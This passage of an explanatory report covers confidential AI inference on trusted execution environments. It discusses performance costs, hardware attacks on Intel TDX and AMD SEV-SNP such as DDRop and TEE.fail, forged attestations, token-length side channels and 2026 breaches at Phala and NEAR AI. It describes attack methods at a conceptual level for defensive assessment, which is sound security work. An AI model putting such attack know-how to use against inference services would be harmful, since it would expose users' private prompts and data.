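5. The receiving GPU decrypts it into protected memory.

The data therefore goes through three rounds of encryption. The VM also can't speed up the copies with pinned memory.

*Confidential LLM Inference* cites a study in which transfers between confidential GPU machines reached only 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones. At those speeds, sending a 10 GB KV cache from a long prompt would take 3.3 seconds instead of 0.25. The user would wait the extra three seconds between prefill and the rest of the answer, unless the server started sending the cache before prefill finished.

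Splitting one model across machines would add more overhead with tensor parallelism, because the machines would have to exchange data at every layer. Encrypting that traffic can add further overhead, and *Confidential LLM Inference* cites figures of up to 90% for IPsec, a common way to do this.

For now, a provider that wants protection should keep each copy of a model on one server and run both prefill and decode there. This is somewhat less efficient, but the slow network path then carries only prompts and answers, which are usually small.

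### Direct access to protected memory

Intel acknowledges that bounce buffers make fast devices much slower. The TDISP protocol would remove the buffers by giving a verified device direct access to the VM's private memory. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

With either version, a single CPU core would no longer limit how fast the weights load. If the network card also supported TDISP, it could again exchange data directly with the GPU through GPUDirect RDMA. The user would then also have to trust the network card's hardware and firmware.

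Processors that support Intel TDX Connect arrived well before the software needed to use it. In *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, AnandP wrote for Intel that many Xeon 6 processors supported the feature and that NVIDIA planned to support it on Blackwell. AnandP expected operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025, and quoted Microsoft's plan to offer the feature on future Azure machines. But in mid-2026 Asad and Grunseid, whose server combined a Xeon 6 processor with Blackwell GPUs, wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was "not yet shipping on this stack".

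Linux developers are adding the feature in stages. In a set of patches for AMD processors, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four:

1. The host encrypts the PCIe link.
2. The VM locks the device's configuration, examines it and accepts the device.
3. The device gets direct access to the VM's private memory.
4. The VM can check the device's certificates and measurements.

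The third stage brings the increase in speed. Linus Torvalds merged link encryption for AMD machines into Linux 6.19, and Kardashevskiy's patches from February 2026 cover the second stage. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption for Intel machines in March and hoped to get it into Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". In September, Intel was still updating its specification for a simplified version of TDX Connect.

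A cloud company could use its own modified software before standard Linux is ready, but it would also need a GPU driver that supports direct access. A buyer who sees TDX Connect on a processor's feature list should therefore ask whether the whole machine uses it. Even NVIDIA's next generation won't necessarily use it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8* describes an eight-GPU Rubin system that protects data between the CPU and GPUs with an "Encrypted Bounce Buffer".

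Rack-scale systems avoid the network problem by connecting many more GPUs with NVLink. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which has encrypted links between all 72 GPUs, a prefill group could send KV caches to a decode group without using the ordinary network. The provider could also split a larger model across the rack.

A model that spans a whole rack can run confidentially only if NVIDIA supports confidential mode across that rack. For Blackwell, NVIDIA lists confidential mode for the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300, and the two HGX systems support it on up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's announcement of the Rubin rack doesn't establish how fast the rack is in confidential mode or whether customers can rent it that way.

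| Technology | What it would improve | Latest known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode on up to eight Blackwell GPUs | Models too large for one GPU | Supported and tested |
| Intel TDX Connect | Loading, cache transfers and networking | In Xeon 6 hardware; standard Linux support in development; Asad and Grunseid's B200 server couldn't use it |
| AMD SEV-TIO | The same | Link encryption in Linux 6.19; direct memory access still to come in February |
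| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Models and services that need more than eight GPUs | Announced, with no speed tests among those described here |

### When a CPU is enough

A small model can avoid the link to the GPU by running entirely on a CPU inside a TEE. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, researchers led by ETH Zurich compared this approach with a protected GPU. They ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Intel servers, using both SGX and TDX. Each server had two processors with AMX, a set of circuits for the matrix arithmetic that language models use.

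| Hardware | Overhead from protection |
|---|---|
| SGX on one processor | 5–6% |
| TDX on one processor | 6–11% |
| TDX on two processors | 12–24% |
| SGX on two processors | Up to 230% |
| One H100 in confidential mode | 4–8% |

The paper summarises the CPU overheads as less than 10% for throughput and 20% for latency, but some of its measurements are higher. Ordinary virtualisation accounts for about 2 to 5 percentage points of TDX's overhead. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights had overheads between 3% and 13%, so the results aren't specific to Llama 2.

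Using two processors is slower because they encrypt the data they exchange, and because the software for SGX and TDX doesn't reliably place data next to the processor that will use it. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors and took longer than 200 milliseconds per token, the limit the researchers chose to match normal reading speed. CPUs are therefore practical for the smaller models but a poor choice for the largest.

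The overhead percentages compare each chip with its own unprotected speed, so a CPU with low overhead can still be slower than a GPU. The H100 produced far more tokens per second than the CPUs, but the researchers put its price at about $30,000, compared with $2,130 and $10,710 for the two kinds of CPU they used.

To compare them as a customer would, they calculated the cost of producing a million tokens:

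cost = hourly rent / (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

Suppose a CPU machine costs $1 an hour and a GPU machine costs $5. If a small batch produces 50 tokens per second on the CPU and 125 on the GPU, a million tokens cost $5.56 on the CPU and $11.11 on the GPU. If a large batch produces 400 tokens per second on the CPU and 2,000 on the GPU, a million tokens cost $0.69 on either machine. These prices and speeds are made up, but the real results followed the same pattern.

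With the 7-billion-weight model and short prompts, the protected GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU. The CPU's cost advantage shrank as batches grew and disappeared at 128 requests. Longer prompts also reduced it, from 86% to minus 10% in tests with four requests at a time.

The number of processor cores also affected the price of each token, which the researchers estimated using Google Cloud's discounted "spot" rates and assuming 128 GB of memory. With few cores, the customer paid mostly for memory, so adding cores made each token cheaper until the machine had about 32. Beyond that, memory speed limited the model and extra cores helped little.

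A hospital that classifies a few short notes at a time with a small model could save money by using a protected CPU. It would also get encrypted main memory, which the H100 lacks. A coding agent that sends tens of thousands of tokens with each request would be much better off with a GPU. The exact point at which a GPU becomes the better choice will have moved since 2025, because it depends on rental prices and on newer chips.

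A service that looks up private documents before answering can also protect that step on CPUs, without taking up GPU capacity. The researchers ran a document database and three search methods inside TDX, and the searches took only 6% to 7% longer.

### Finding and paying for protected hardware

NVIDIA makes most of the accelerators used for protected inference. Schambach and colleagues also mention TEEs on Graphcore's AI chips, called IPUs. To use a chip's TEE, a customer needs a cloud that rents the chip and a model server that runs on it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses Apple's own chips, and Meta has a private service for WhatsApp, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Both companies built these systems for their own products.

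*Confidential LLM Inference* reported in 2025 that NVIDIA's older A100 had no confidential mode and that customers couldn't use the mode on a slice of a GPU. A company with a small model therefore had to rent a whole H100, even if the model used only part of it.

At that time, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud were the only large clouds that offered the H100 in confidential mode for regular use. The choice has since widened. For example, Phala's *Private Inference* advertises Intel TDX machines with H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs. Customers should check which GPUs a provider offers in confidential mode, because a provider may have the right GPU model without having switched the mode on.

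The price difference depends on both the rent and the loss of speed:

relative cost per token = (protected rent / ordinary rent) / (1 − throughput lost)

If a cloud charged 10% more for a protected machine and throughput fell by 5%, each token would cost about 16% more. An unpatched server that loses 39% of its throughput would make each token cost about 64% more even at the same rent, so the choice of server software can affect the cost per token more than a moderate surcharge does. Some providers, such as Cohere, charge no more for the protected version.

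Supply may also limit how quickly large developers can offer protected inference. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was still acquiring confidential computing capacity to expand Private Inference, according to Shekar, who leads the project. This may reflect a shortage of suitable machines, or just the need for more capacity that comes with expanding any new service. OpenAI had not disclosed how the service works, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it needed new hardware or could switch existing GPUs to confidential mode.

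## What can an attacker who controls the host or the network still do?

Whoever runs a protected server still controls its hypervisor, its startup firmware and physical access to the machine. Someone who only watches the network can see encrypted packets. Researchers have found ways to exploit all of these. The attacks differ mainly in the access they require: control of the host's software, that control plus a few minutes at the machine, or only a view of the network traffic.

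### Attacks that need only the host's software

TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to keep out an attacker who controls the host's software, so when such an attack succeeds, Intel and AMD treat it as a flaw and issue a patch.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two attacks on SEV-SNP in November. Mior targets the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. A team at ETH Zurich started the server with part of this table unprotected, without causing an error. In all 1,000 attempts, the hypervisor could then turn on debugging for a confidential VM and read or change its memory. The team also gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation described the harmless software.

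The attacker also has to control the server's BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. The operator of a GPU server should be able to control both without difficulty, and *Mior* (2026) classifies the attack as software-only. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. *Mior* reports running the attack on one Zen 5 processor and describes the two previous generations as potentially affected.

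The Skyfall attack recovers data that a VM leaves behind inside the processor. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to a shortcut the CPU uses to find data in its cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but they had changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the right place. They say a real attacker could instead run the VM one small step at a time until the key appeared.

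*StackWarp* shows that a malicious host can disturb a confidential VM running on one thread of a processor core by changing settings on the core's other thread. The paper demonstrates using this to recover a private key and to log in without the password, even on fully patched Zen 5 processors. It concludes that leaving thread sharing on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees.

A host can also attack through data that the VM trusts. When a VM starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the kernel runs with full access to the VM's memory. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced such an attack, called BadAML, on SEV-SNP. If the attestation doesn't cover the tables, it looks the same whether or not the host has tampered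 with them. Intel's firmware can measure the tables, but according to the post, Google Cloud publishes no signed values for a client to compare the measurements with.

Choosing Intel over AMD doesn't avoid software flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among the November advisories.

Patches can take months to reach a server. AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated 12 August, but AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Operators then have to install the update. A client can protect itself by refusing machines whose attestation shows old firmware, unless the flaw also lets the attacker forge the version number.

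### Attacks that need a few minutes at the machine

The way servers encrypt their main memory creates a problem that is harder to fix. The encryption keeps data secret but doesn't guarantee that the processor reads back the last data it wrote, a property called freshness.

Suppose a VM's memory holds the setting "access: everyone", and the VM changes it to "access: owner". If an attacker stops the new value from reaching the memory chip, the old ciphertext stays there. It still decrypts correctly, so the VM reads "access: everyone" and keeps running.

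Intel's original SGX on ordinary PCs protected against this kind of replay. It could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel dropped the replay protection in its server processors to raise that limit to 1 TB, as *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains. The server processors also always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker who watches the memory can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it.

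Three attacks exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small board that someone inserts between the processor and a memory module. The attacker must also control the host's software.

**Battering RAM**, an attack made public in autumn 2025, uses a board costing about $50 to replay or corrupt encrypted memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affects SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now in common use.

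**TEE.fail** followed in October 2025. It works on DDR5, the newer type of memory, and only observes memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts; earlier researchers had estimated the cost at about $170,000. By recognising repeated ciphertexts while an Intel enclave signed a single report, they worked out a key that Intel uses to certify attestations, on a machine with the latest patches and Intel's best security status.

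They also took signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5. Zen 5 has a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it can't stop someone who taps the wires.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes an estimate that an attacker needs three minutes at the machine, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates about 15.

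**DDRop**, an attack from September 2026, discards memory writes that the attacker chooses. The parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). Its board is small and runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. After one short visit to install the board, the attacker can do everything else remotely.

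On TDX, the researchers dropped the writes with which the TDX module clears a new page table. The table then kept contents the attacker had prepared, and a VM belonging to the attacker could reach any address in the server's memory. This led to three results:

- reading a victim VM's private memory
- switching a victim VM into debug mode, copying its memory as plain text and then restoring the original state
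- giving the attacker's own VM the launch measurement of a trusted one

The debug attack succeeds 50% of the time, so an attacker who can keep trying needs about two attempts on average. The attack doesn't change the victim's attestation.

*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the first two results hold only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. A stricter optional mode, cryptographic integrity, detects tampering with data encrypted under another VM's key. The false measurement works in both modes because the attacker changes only their own VM's data.

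On SEV-SNP, DDRop can make a protected VM continue with old data, but the researchers report forged attestations only for TDX.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $200 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| What the board does | Redirects reads and writes | Listens | Drops writes |
| Weakness it uses | No freshness | Repeated ciphertexts | No freshness |
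| TEEs affected | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

None of these boards accesses the GPU's memory, but prompts, answers and weights also pass through the VM's memory, so an attacker who can read them there doesn't need to attack the GPU.

### What a forged attestation does to a client

A client that follows every step of the normal check can still send its prompt to the wrong machine. Suppose an attacker has stolen the signing key of one Intel server. The client sends a fresh nonce. The attacker writes a report containing the nonce, the measurements of the published software and the attacker's own public key, then signs it with the stolen key. The certificates lead back to Intel, the nonce is right and every hash matches, so the client encrypts its prompt with the attacker's public key.

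An attacker with a stolen key can sign such a report on a machine that isn't a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a demonstration in which a report with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest trust level. The attacker can also use one stolen key to sign reports for any number of fake servers, until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key.

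With an altered measurement, as in DDRop and Mior, the report comes from a real TEE with a real key but identifies the wrong software. This gives the attacker less freedom, because every false VM has to run on the compromised machine, though the result is the same for that machine's user.

All protections that depend on attestation fail together. The attacker can read prompts, run a cheaper model than the promised one, and change answers. A key service that releases the decryption key for a closed model's weights would also send it to the attacker.

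GPU attestation doesn't protect the client if an attacker can forge a TDX report. Chuang and colleagues presented a forged TDX report alongside a genuine GPU report from a different computer, without stealing a key from NVIDIA. The software in the confidential VM is supposed to catch such a swap, but when the TDX report is forged, the client can't tell whether that software ran. The researchers tested this on two applications built with dstack, one of them a front end for a language model, and passed NVIDIA's check while running the work without any protection.

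An attacker may not need to compromise the machine the client meant to use. *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) describes research led by Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines an encrypted connection with an attestation. The researchers found that an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's private service for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

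If a provider has 1,000 machines with identical measurements and the client will accept any of them, an attacker can pick the easiest one to reach.

### Intel's and AMD's response

AMD's and Intel's security guarantees for their TEEs exclude attacks that need physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists the affected processors, which include the current Xeon 6.

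SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to guard their machines and pointed to a memory encryption feature on some Xeon processors that can add protection. Software and firmware updates can't remove the weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so the attacks should keep working for as long as these machines are in service.

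The researchers object that excluding physical attacks leaves out the cloud provider, the party customers most want protection from. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the provider, whose technicians can open the rack. They also mention contractors, tampering during delivery, and authorities who demand access to a machine.

Intel and AMD have a fair defense. They never promised to stop an attacker with a board and a soldering iron, and restoring freshness checks for a terabyte of memory would probably slow it down. But the criticism is also fair, because many companies that build services on these chips go further than the chip makers and promise that users needn't trust the operator.

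The dispute over BuilderNet, an Ethereum blockchain service that runs in TDX, shows how much depends on the operator. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated that a malicious operator could extract the service's secrets and trade on them undetected. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a test copy in a laboratory and that the attack didn't change the real service's threat model.

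### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a model's answer from message lengths, without breaking any TEE. Chat services usually stream answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but barely changes its length. If the server sends "You", " have" and " diabetes" in separate messages, the eavesdropper can see that they contain three, five and nine characters.

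In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to guess the text of an answer from the sequence of its token lengths. It accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

Grouping tokens blurs these lengths, but packet sizes and timing can still reveal the topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to distinguish questions about money laundering from unrelated ones, using only the sizes of the encrypted packets and the gaps between them. Across 28 models, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic with the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged.

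That test contained far more sensitive questions than real traffic would, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the results for one sensitive conversation among 10,000 others. For many models, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the sensitive conversations with no false alarms. In a million conversations, about 100 would be on the topic, and an observer would identify 5 to 20 of them. The attack would usually miss any one person's sensitive conversation, but it could still help a government looking for people to investigate.

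A TEE doesn't change any of this, because the packets leave the protected machine with the same sizes and at the same times. The usual defence is padding, which adds meaningless bytes before encryption. If the server pads every token to 32 bytes, the words in the example all become the same size, and a 1,000-token answer takes up only 32 KB. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added protections after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem.

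Fixed-size padding hides the length of each token but not the number of tokens or the time between them. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in batches, and adding fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. A server could hide more by sending the whole answer at once, padded to one of a few standard sizes, but the user would see nothing until the answer was finished.

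The host's operator can observe more than someone on the network. Even if the server sent padded batches over the network, the operator could probably time each token as it crosses the bounce buffer between the GPU and the CPU.

### Refusing service

A TEE does not guarantee availability. The operator can shut down the VM, take away its processor time, delete the encrypted weights or drop its network packets. For most users this is no worse than an ordinary API, which can also go offline. A company that depends on one TEE-based provider still needs a backup.

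Refusing service is more dangerous if the client responds by switching to an unprotected server. Suppose a coding agent uses an ordinary API whenever it can't reach an attested server. The operator, or anyone who can block the connection, can then make the agent send its next prompt unprotected by causing attestation to fail. The agent should stop and ask the developer instead.

### Which operators does this matter for?

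The physical attacks matter least at a large cloud company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a company building a blockchain with TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it in a live server and avoid notice. An administrator working remotely couldn't do this, so the TEE still protects the data from most of the company's staff.

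A trusted execution environment gives less protection against the cloud company as a whole, or against a government that can compel the company. The post argues that an authority with power over both the cloud company and the chip maker could get the encrypted data from the former and the keys from the latter, though it describes the chip maker's part in this as speculative.

The attacks matter most when the machine's owner is unknown. Some networks let anyone contribute a server that passes attestation. The owner can open the case at home, take as long as necessary and try again after a mistake. A $159 board is a small expense for such an owner. A valid attestation from one of these servers is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will stay private.

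The same problem arises when a developer licenses closed weights to run on a customer's premises, but here the customer is the potential attacker. In the earlier example, the hospital licensing the model owns the server room. If the weights are worth millions, the developer can't rely on TDX or SEV-SNP alone to stop a determined customer from copying them, and has to rely on the contract as well.

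**Proof of location** is meant to distinguish these cases by adding a statement about who holds the machine. Azure's attestation already includes a certificate chain leading to Microsoft. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google's ordinary TDX machines had nothing similar when it was written. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own server, and the attestation would look just like one from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

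Intel has designed a more general method, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. A hosting company signs a statement that it controls the processor with a certain identifier, and the client checks that the attestation contains the same identifier. Smaller hosting companies could use this method too, but the tools weren't yet available when the post appeared. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, relies on witnesses to confirm where a machine is, so it doesn't need the cloud company's cooperation.

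A stricter client can accept only processors on an approved list. If an attacker steals the signing key of a server at home, the forged reports will carry valid signatures, but the client will refuse them because that server's processor isn't on the list. The attacker would have to steal a key from a listed machine instead, which means getting past the guards. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or approved lists.

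These defences still require some of the trust that the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary, because a statement from Microsoft about its own building is only as reliable as Microsoft's guards and staff. A company that already rents from a large cloud can reasonably accept that. A user of a small provider should ask who owns the machines, who can enter the room, and whether the client would notice if its prompts went somewhere else.

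## What has gone wrong in services that already work this way?

Two companies that sell protected inference, Phala and NEAR AI, disclosed breaches in November 2026. Both attackers got in through ordinary software, without needing to forge an attestation or put a board in a memory slot. The Phala breach was discovered through a study of the wider inference market, which found that providers without TEEs were leaking prompts too.

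### Two million planted secrets

From July to November 2026, Moore and colleagues at the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of credentials, such as keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Constantin explained in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) that anyone who used one of these secrets must have read the prompt containing it.

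Attackers broke into at least three providers, the first in mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The provider had rejected some of these requests before they reached a model, which indicates, according to The Hacker News, that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours, searched the account for more secrets and tried to add new users. One attacker appears to have breached two of the providers, because the same rented server used secrets from both.

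In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag, which can't protect a request that an attacker copies on arrival. Encrypting the prompt for a TEE would have helped in the October case, since the attacker would have copied only ciphertext.

Three is a minimum, because the method would have missed anyone who copied source code but didn't use the Amazon keys. The providers were also handling real customers' requests at the time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

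In other leaks, which involved no break-in, sellers on an inference marketplace offered the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected the prompts they received. Most of the sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. That person also tested a key that Dragos had sent through a different router. The router had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

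A Chinese AI lab's automated systems fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. Dragos didn't name the lab. On 24 November, the Chinese developer MiniMax published an explanation in response to OpenRouter's findings. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said a security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically. It found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders, and it disabled the system on the forwarding routes it had confirmed.

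That would explain why a machine opened the links, although it still means MiniMax kept part of some zero-retention requests. It wouldn't explain another of Dragos's findings. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the prompt. The Hacker News doesn't name the provider.

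A written contract doesn't prevent a provider from keeping data. The software company Notion disclosed that its provider, Fireworks AI, had kept data despite agreeing not to (Kang, *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, 2026).

### OpenRouter's response

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified every customer who might be affected. The researchers had found no breach of OpenRouter itself. Endpoints must now pass validation to regain the status. OpenRouter is also adapting the Dragos method to keep testing providers, and tracing network paths to detect requests being passed on to other companies.

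OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Miller, citing a post on X, writes that they are apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Those may not be the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter's announcement also links to a notice from Together, a provider not on Miller's list, about prompts that leaked in June and July.

### Phala's bypass mode

Phala runs models only in TEEs, which should have made this theft impossible, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, according to Miller, who cites the company's incident report. The attacker also needed access to Phala's systems and got it through the monitoring dashboard, which the TEE didn't protect. Kang, citing the same report, adds that the attacker could read inference requests even though the hardware worked as designed.

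Phala had received warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported production traffic passing through software left in development bypass mode. In May, *Is private inference real yet?* listed a related problem with the models that Phala ran itself for an API service called RedPill. All of these models started from dstack's development operating system, and a startup script then gave the operator's login key full administrator access to the VM. Phala hadn't switched to the production system, which would have closed this route without any change to the application. Miller doesn't say whether the November attacker used the same route.

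Most people whose prompts went to Phala could not have checked for any of this. OpenRouter supplied most of Phala's traffic, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November, when it stopped. Because an ordinary router decrypts the prompts it forwards, users have to rely on the router to check the machine's attestation.

Customers who connected to Phala directly were in a better position. A client that accepted only the production operating system would have refused the machines listed in May. It would also have refused the November server if the bypass mode changed something the attestation measured.

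Phala had disclosed a separate incident in June. According to its *Security incident notice* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in Phala's cloud service to add a malicious startup script to some customers' confidential VMs. The script may have read passwords and other secrets after the VMs decrypted them. Phala fixed the flaw about 17 hours after the first confirmed attack.

The incident affected only VMs whose keys came from what Phala calls its "offchain" key service, not those that used a smart contract to control their keys. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) suggests a reason. The startup script is part of the configuration that dstack hashes, so a changed script would produce a hash that the contract hadn't approved. If this explanation is right, attestation protected VMs when someone other than Phala's own service decided which configurations were acceptable.

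### NEAR AI's unlocked route

At NEAR AI, the protection was on and the server was running the published software. Miller describes how the attacker got in anyway:

1. SGLang, the model server inside the TEE, has a network route for updating the model's weights. This route can turn the data it receives into running code.
2. SGLang's design relies on an administrator password to protect the route, but NEAR AI had never set one.
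3. NEAR AI's own proxy stood between the route and the internet. A bug in the proxy let an outside request through.
4. Between 6 and 8 November, the attacker used this request to run code on the server.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. The attacker then moved from that server into the rest of the company's infrastructure and downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that had never run in a TEE. The company found no sign that anyone had accessed stored conversations or uploaded files in its Private Chat product.

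NEAR AI replaced its credentials, fixed all its inference servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. In its report, the company attributes the attack to a vulnerability in SGLang. According to Miller, NEAR AI shares the blame, because a password or a sound proxy would have stopped the attack without any change to SGLang.

Attestation couldn't have detected the attack, because the attacker took over approved code while it was running. A client that performed every check would still have sent its prompt to the compromised machine.

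Some users may still not know whether the attacker could see their prompts. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reported that NEAR AI had not said whether it contacted people whose requests passed through the server that day. The browser company Brave runs the GLM 5.3 Flash model in NEAR AI's TEEs for its Leo assistant, and NEAR AI had not said whether those chats were affected. Miller's evidence for the missing password includes a configuration file for that model, but this doesn't show which server the attacker reached.

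### Comparing the breaches

| | Phala, June | NEAR AI, November | Phala, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the protection on? | Yes | Yes | No, the server was in a bypass mode |
| How the attacker got in | Flaw in the cloud service's API | Route without a password, and a bug in the proxy | Monitoring dashboard |
| What the attacker could read | Secrets in some customers' settings | Requests on one server | Inference requests |
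| Could a strict client have refused the machine? | Yes, if it accepted only the original configuration | No | If the bypass changed a measured value |

The two Phala incidents were failures to use or enforce attestation, and stricter checks could have limited the damage. In the NEAR AI incident, attestation correctly identified the code, but the code itself failed. NEAR AI needed better software, and customers could have done little about the failure at the time.

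These cases don't provide a failure rate for protected inference. One of the three providers that OpenRouter reportedly removed sells only protected inference. That is a much larger proportion than TEE providers' tiny share of OpenRouter's tokens, but with only three removals, the difference could be due to chance. Token counts are also a poor basis for comparison, because attackers breach companies, however many tokens those companies handle. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many providers of each kind there were, how long each had operated, and how many breaches nobody had noticed. The Dragos findings suggest that ordinary providers could have had many unnoticed breaches.

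### Who had checked the software?

Two zkSecurity consultants examined parts of dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025, in the only professional audit that Miller knows of. They looked at the code that connects TLS to attestation, the program that supplies keys to applications, the disk encryption tool and the operating system images. Phala fixed the problems they reported.

The consultants recommended further audits of the key management service and the library that verifies Intel's signed reports, two parts that are central to the system's security and that they had not fully covered. In January 2026, an outside researcher reported weaknesses in dstack's attestation checks. Phala's *dstack security update* describes the fixes, which included changes to that library. Phala also made some checks mandatory that it had previously left to each user's policy.

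A full audit of dstack wouldn't have found NEAR AI's problem, because SGLang and NEAR AI's proxy are separate programs. A company called teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, came closer by voluntarily reviewing every software image that NEAR AI had released since July. In August, its reviewers noted that SGLang's control routes had no password. In September, they noted that only the proxy stood between those routes and the internet. But they didn't realise that one of the routes could run code, and they missed the bug in the proxy, as teemoon later acknowledged.

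Four volunteer reviews had also missed the flaw in Venice's encryption. Miller adds that none of the private inference providers he knows of offers a bug bounty (a standing reward for reporting flaws) for these services, whereas Apple offers one for Private Cloud Compute.

The checks can also be incomplete. Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine kinds of recurring failure. In some cases, verification succeeded even though the service was running a different model or there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

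In May, the *Is private inference real yet?* registry gave Phala's own models its lowest grade, Stage 0, because the operator had login access. It gave NEAR AI a higher grade, Stage 1, provided that customers used a strict client. Six months later, attackers had breached both companies. The registry had correctly identified a weakness at Phala, but its grades cover whether outsiders can tell what is running and who can change it, so a service can get a good grade and still contain a serious bug.

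### What would have helped?

The simplest protection for NEAR AI would have been to remove unnecessary code. A server that loads its weights at startup doesn't need to accept new ones over the network, so its operator can remove the code that accepts them. The operator can also keep credentials for other systems out of the VM and block most outgoing connections, which would make it harder for an attacker to reach those systems or send prompts elsewhere. Making a model server short enough for one person to read is much harder. Xie and colleagues could keep the protected part of their router short because it only forwards requests, whereas SGLang has to manage GPUs, batches and caches for many kinds of model.

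The first remedy for Phala's November breach would be to ensure that enabling any bypass mode changes a measurement, and that client software rejects that measurement by default. Providers can apply the same rule to their own servers by releasing the key for the service's TLS certificate only to machines running the production system. A server in a development mode then can't impersonate the real service, even if an engineer connects it to customer traffic by mistake.

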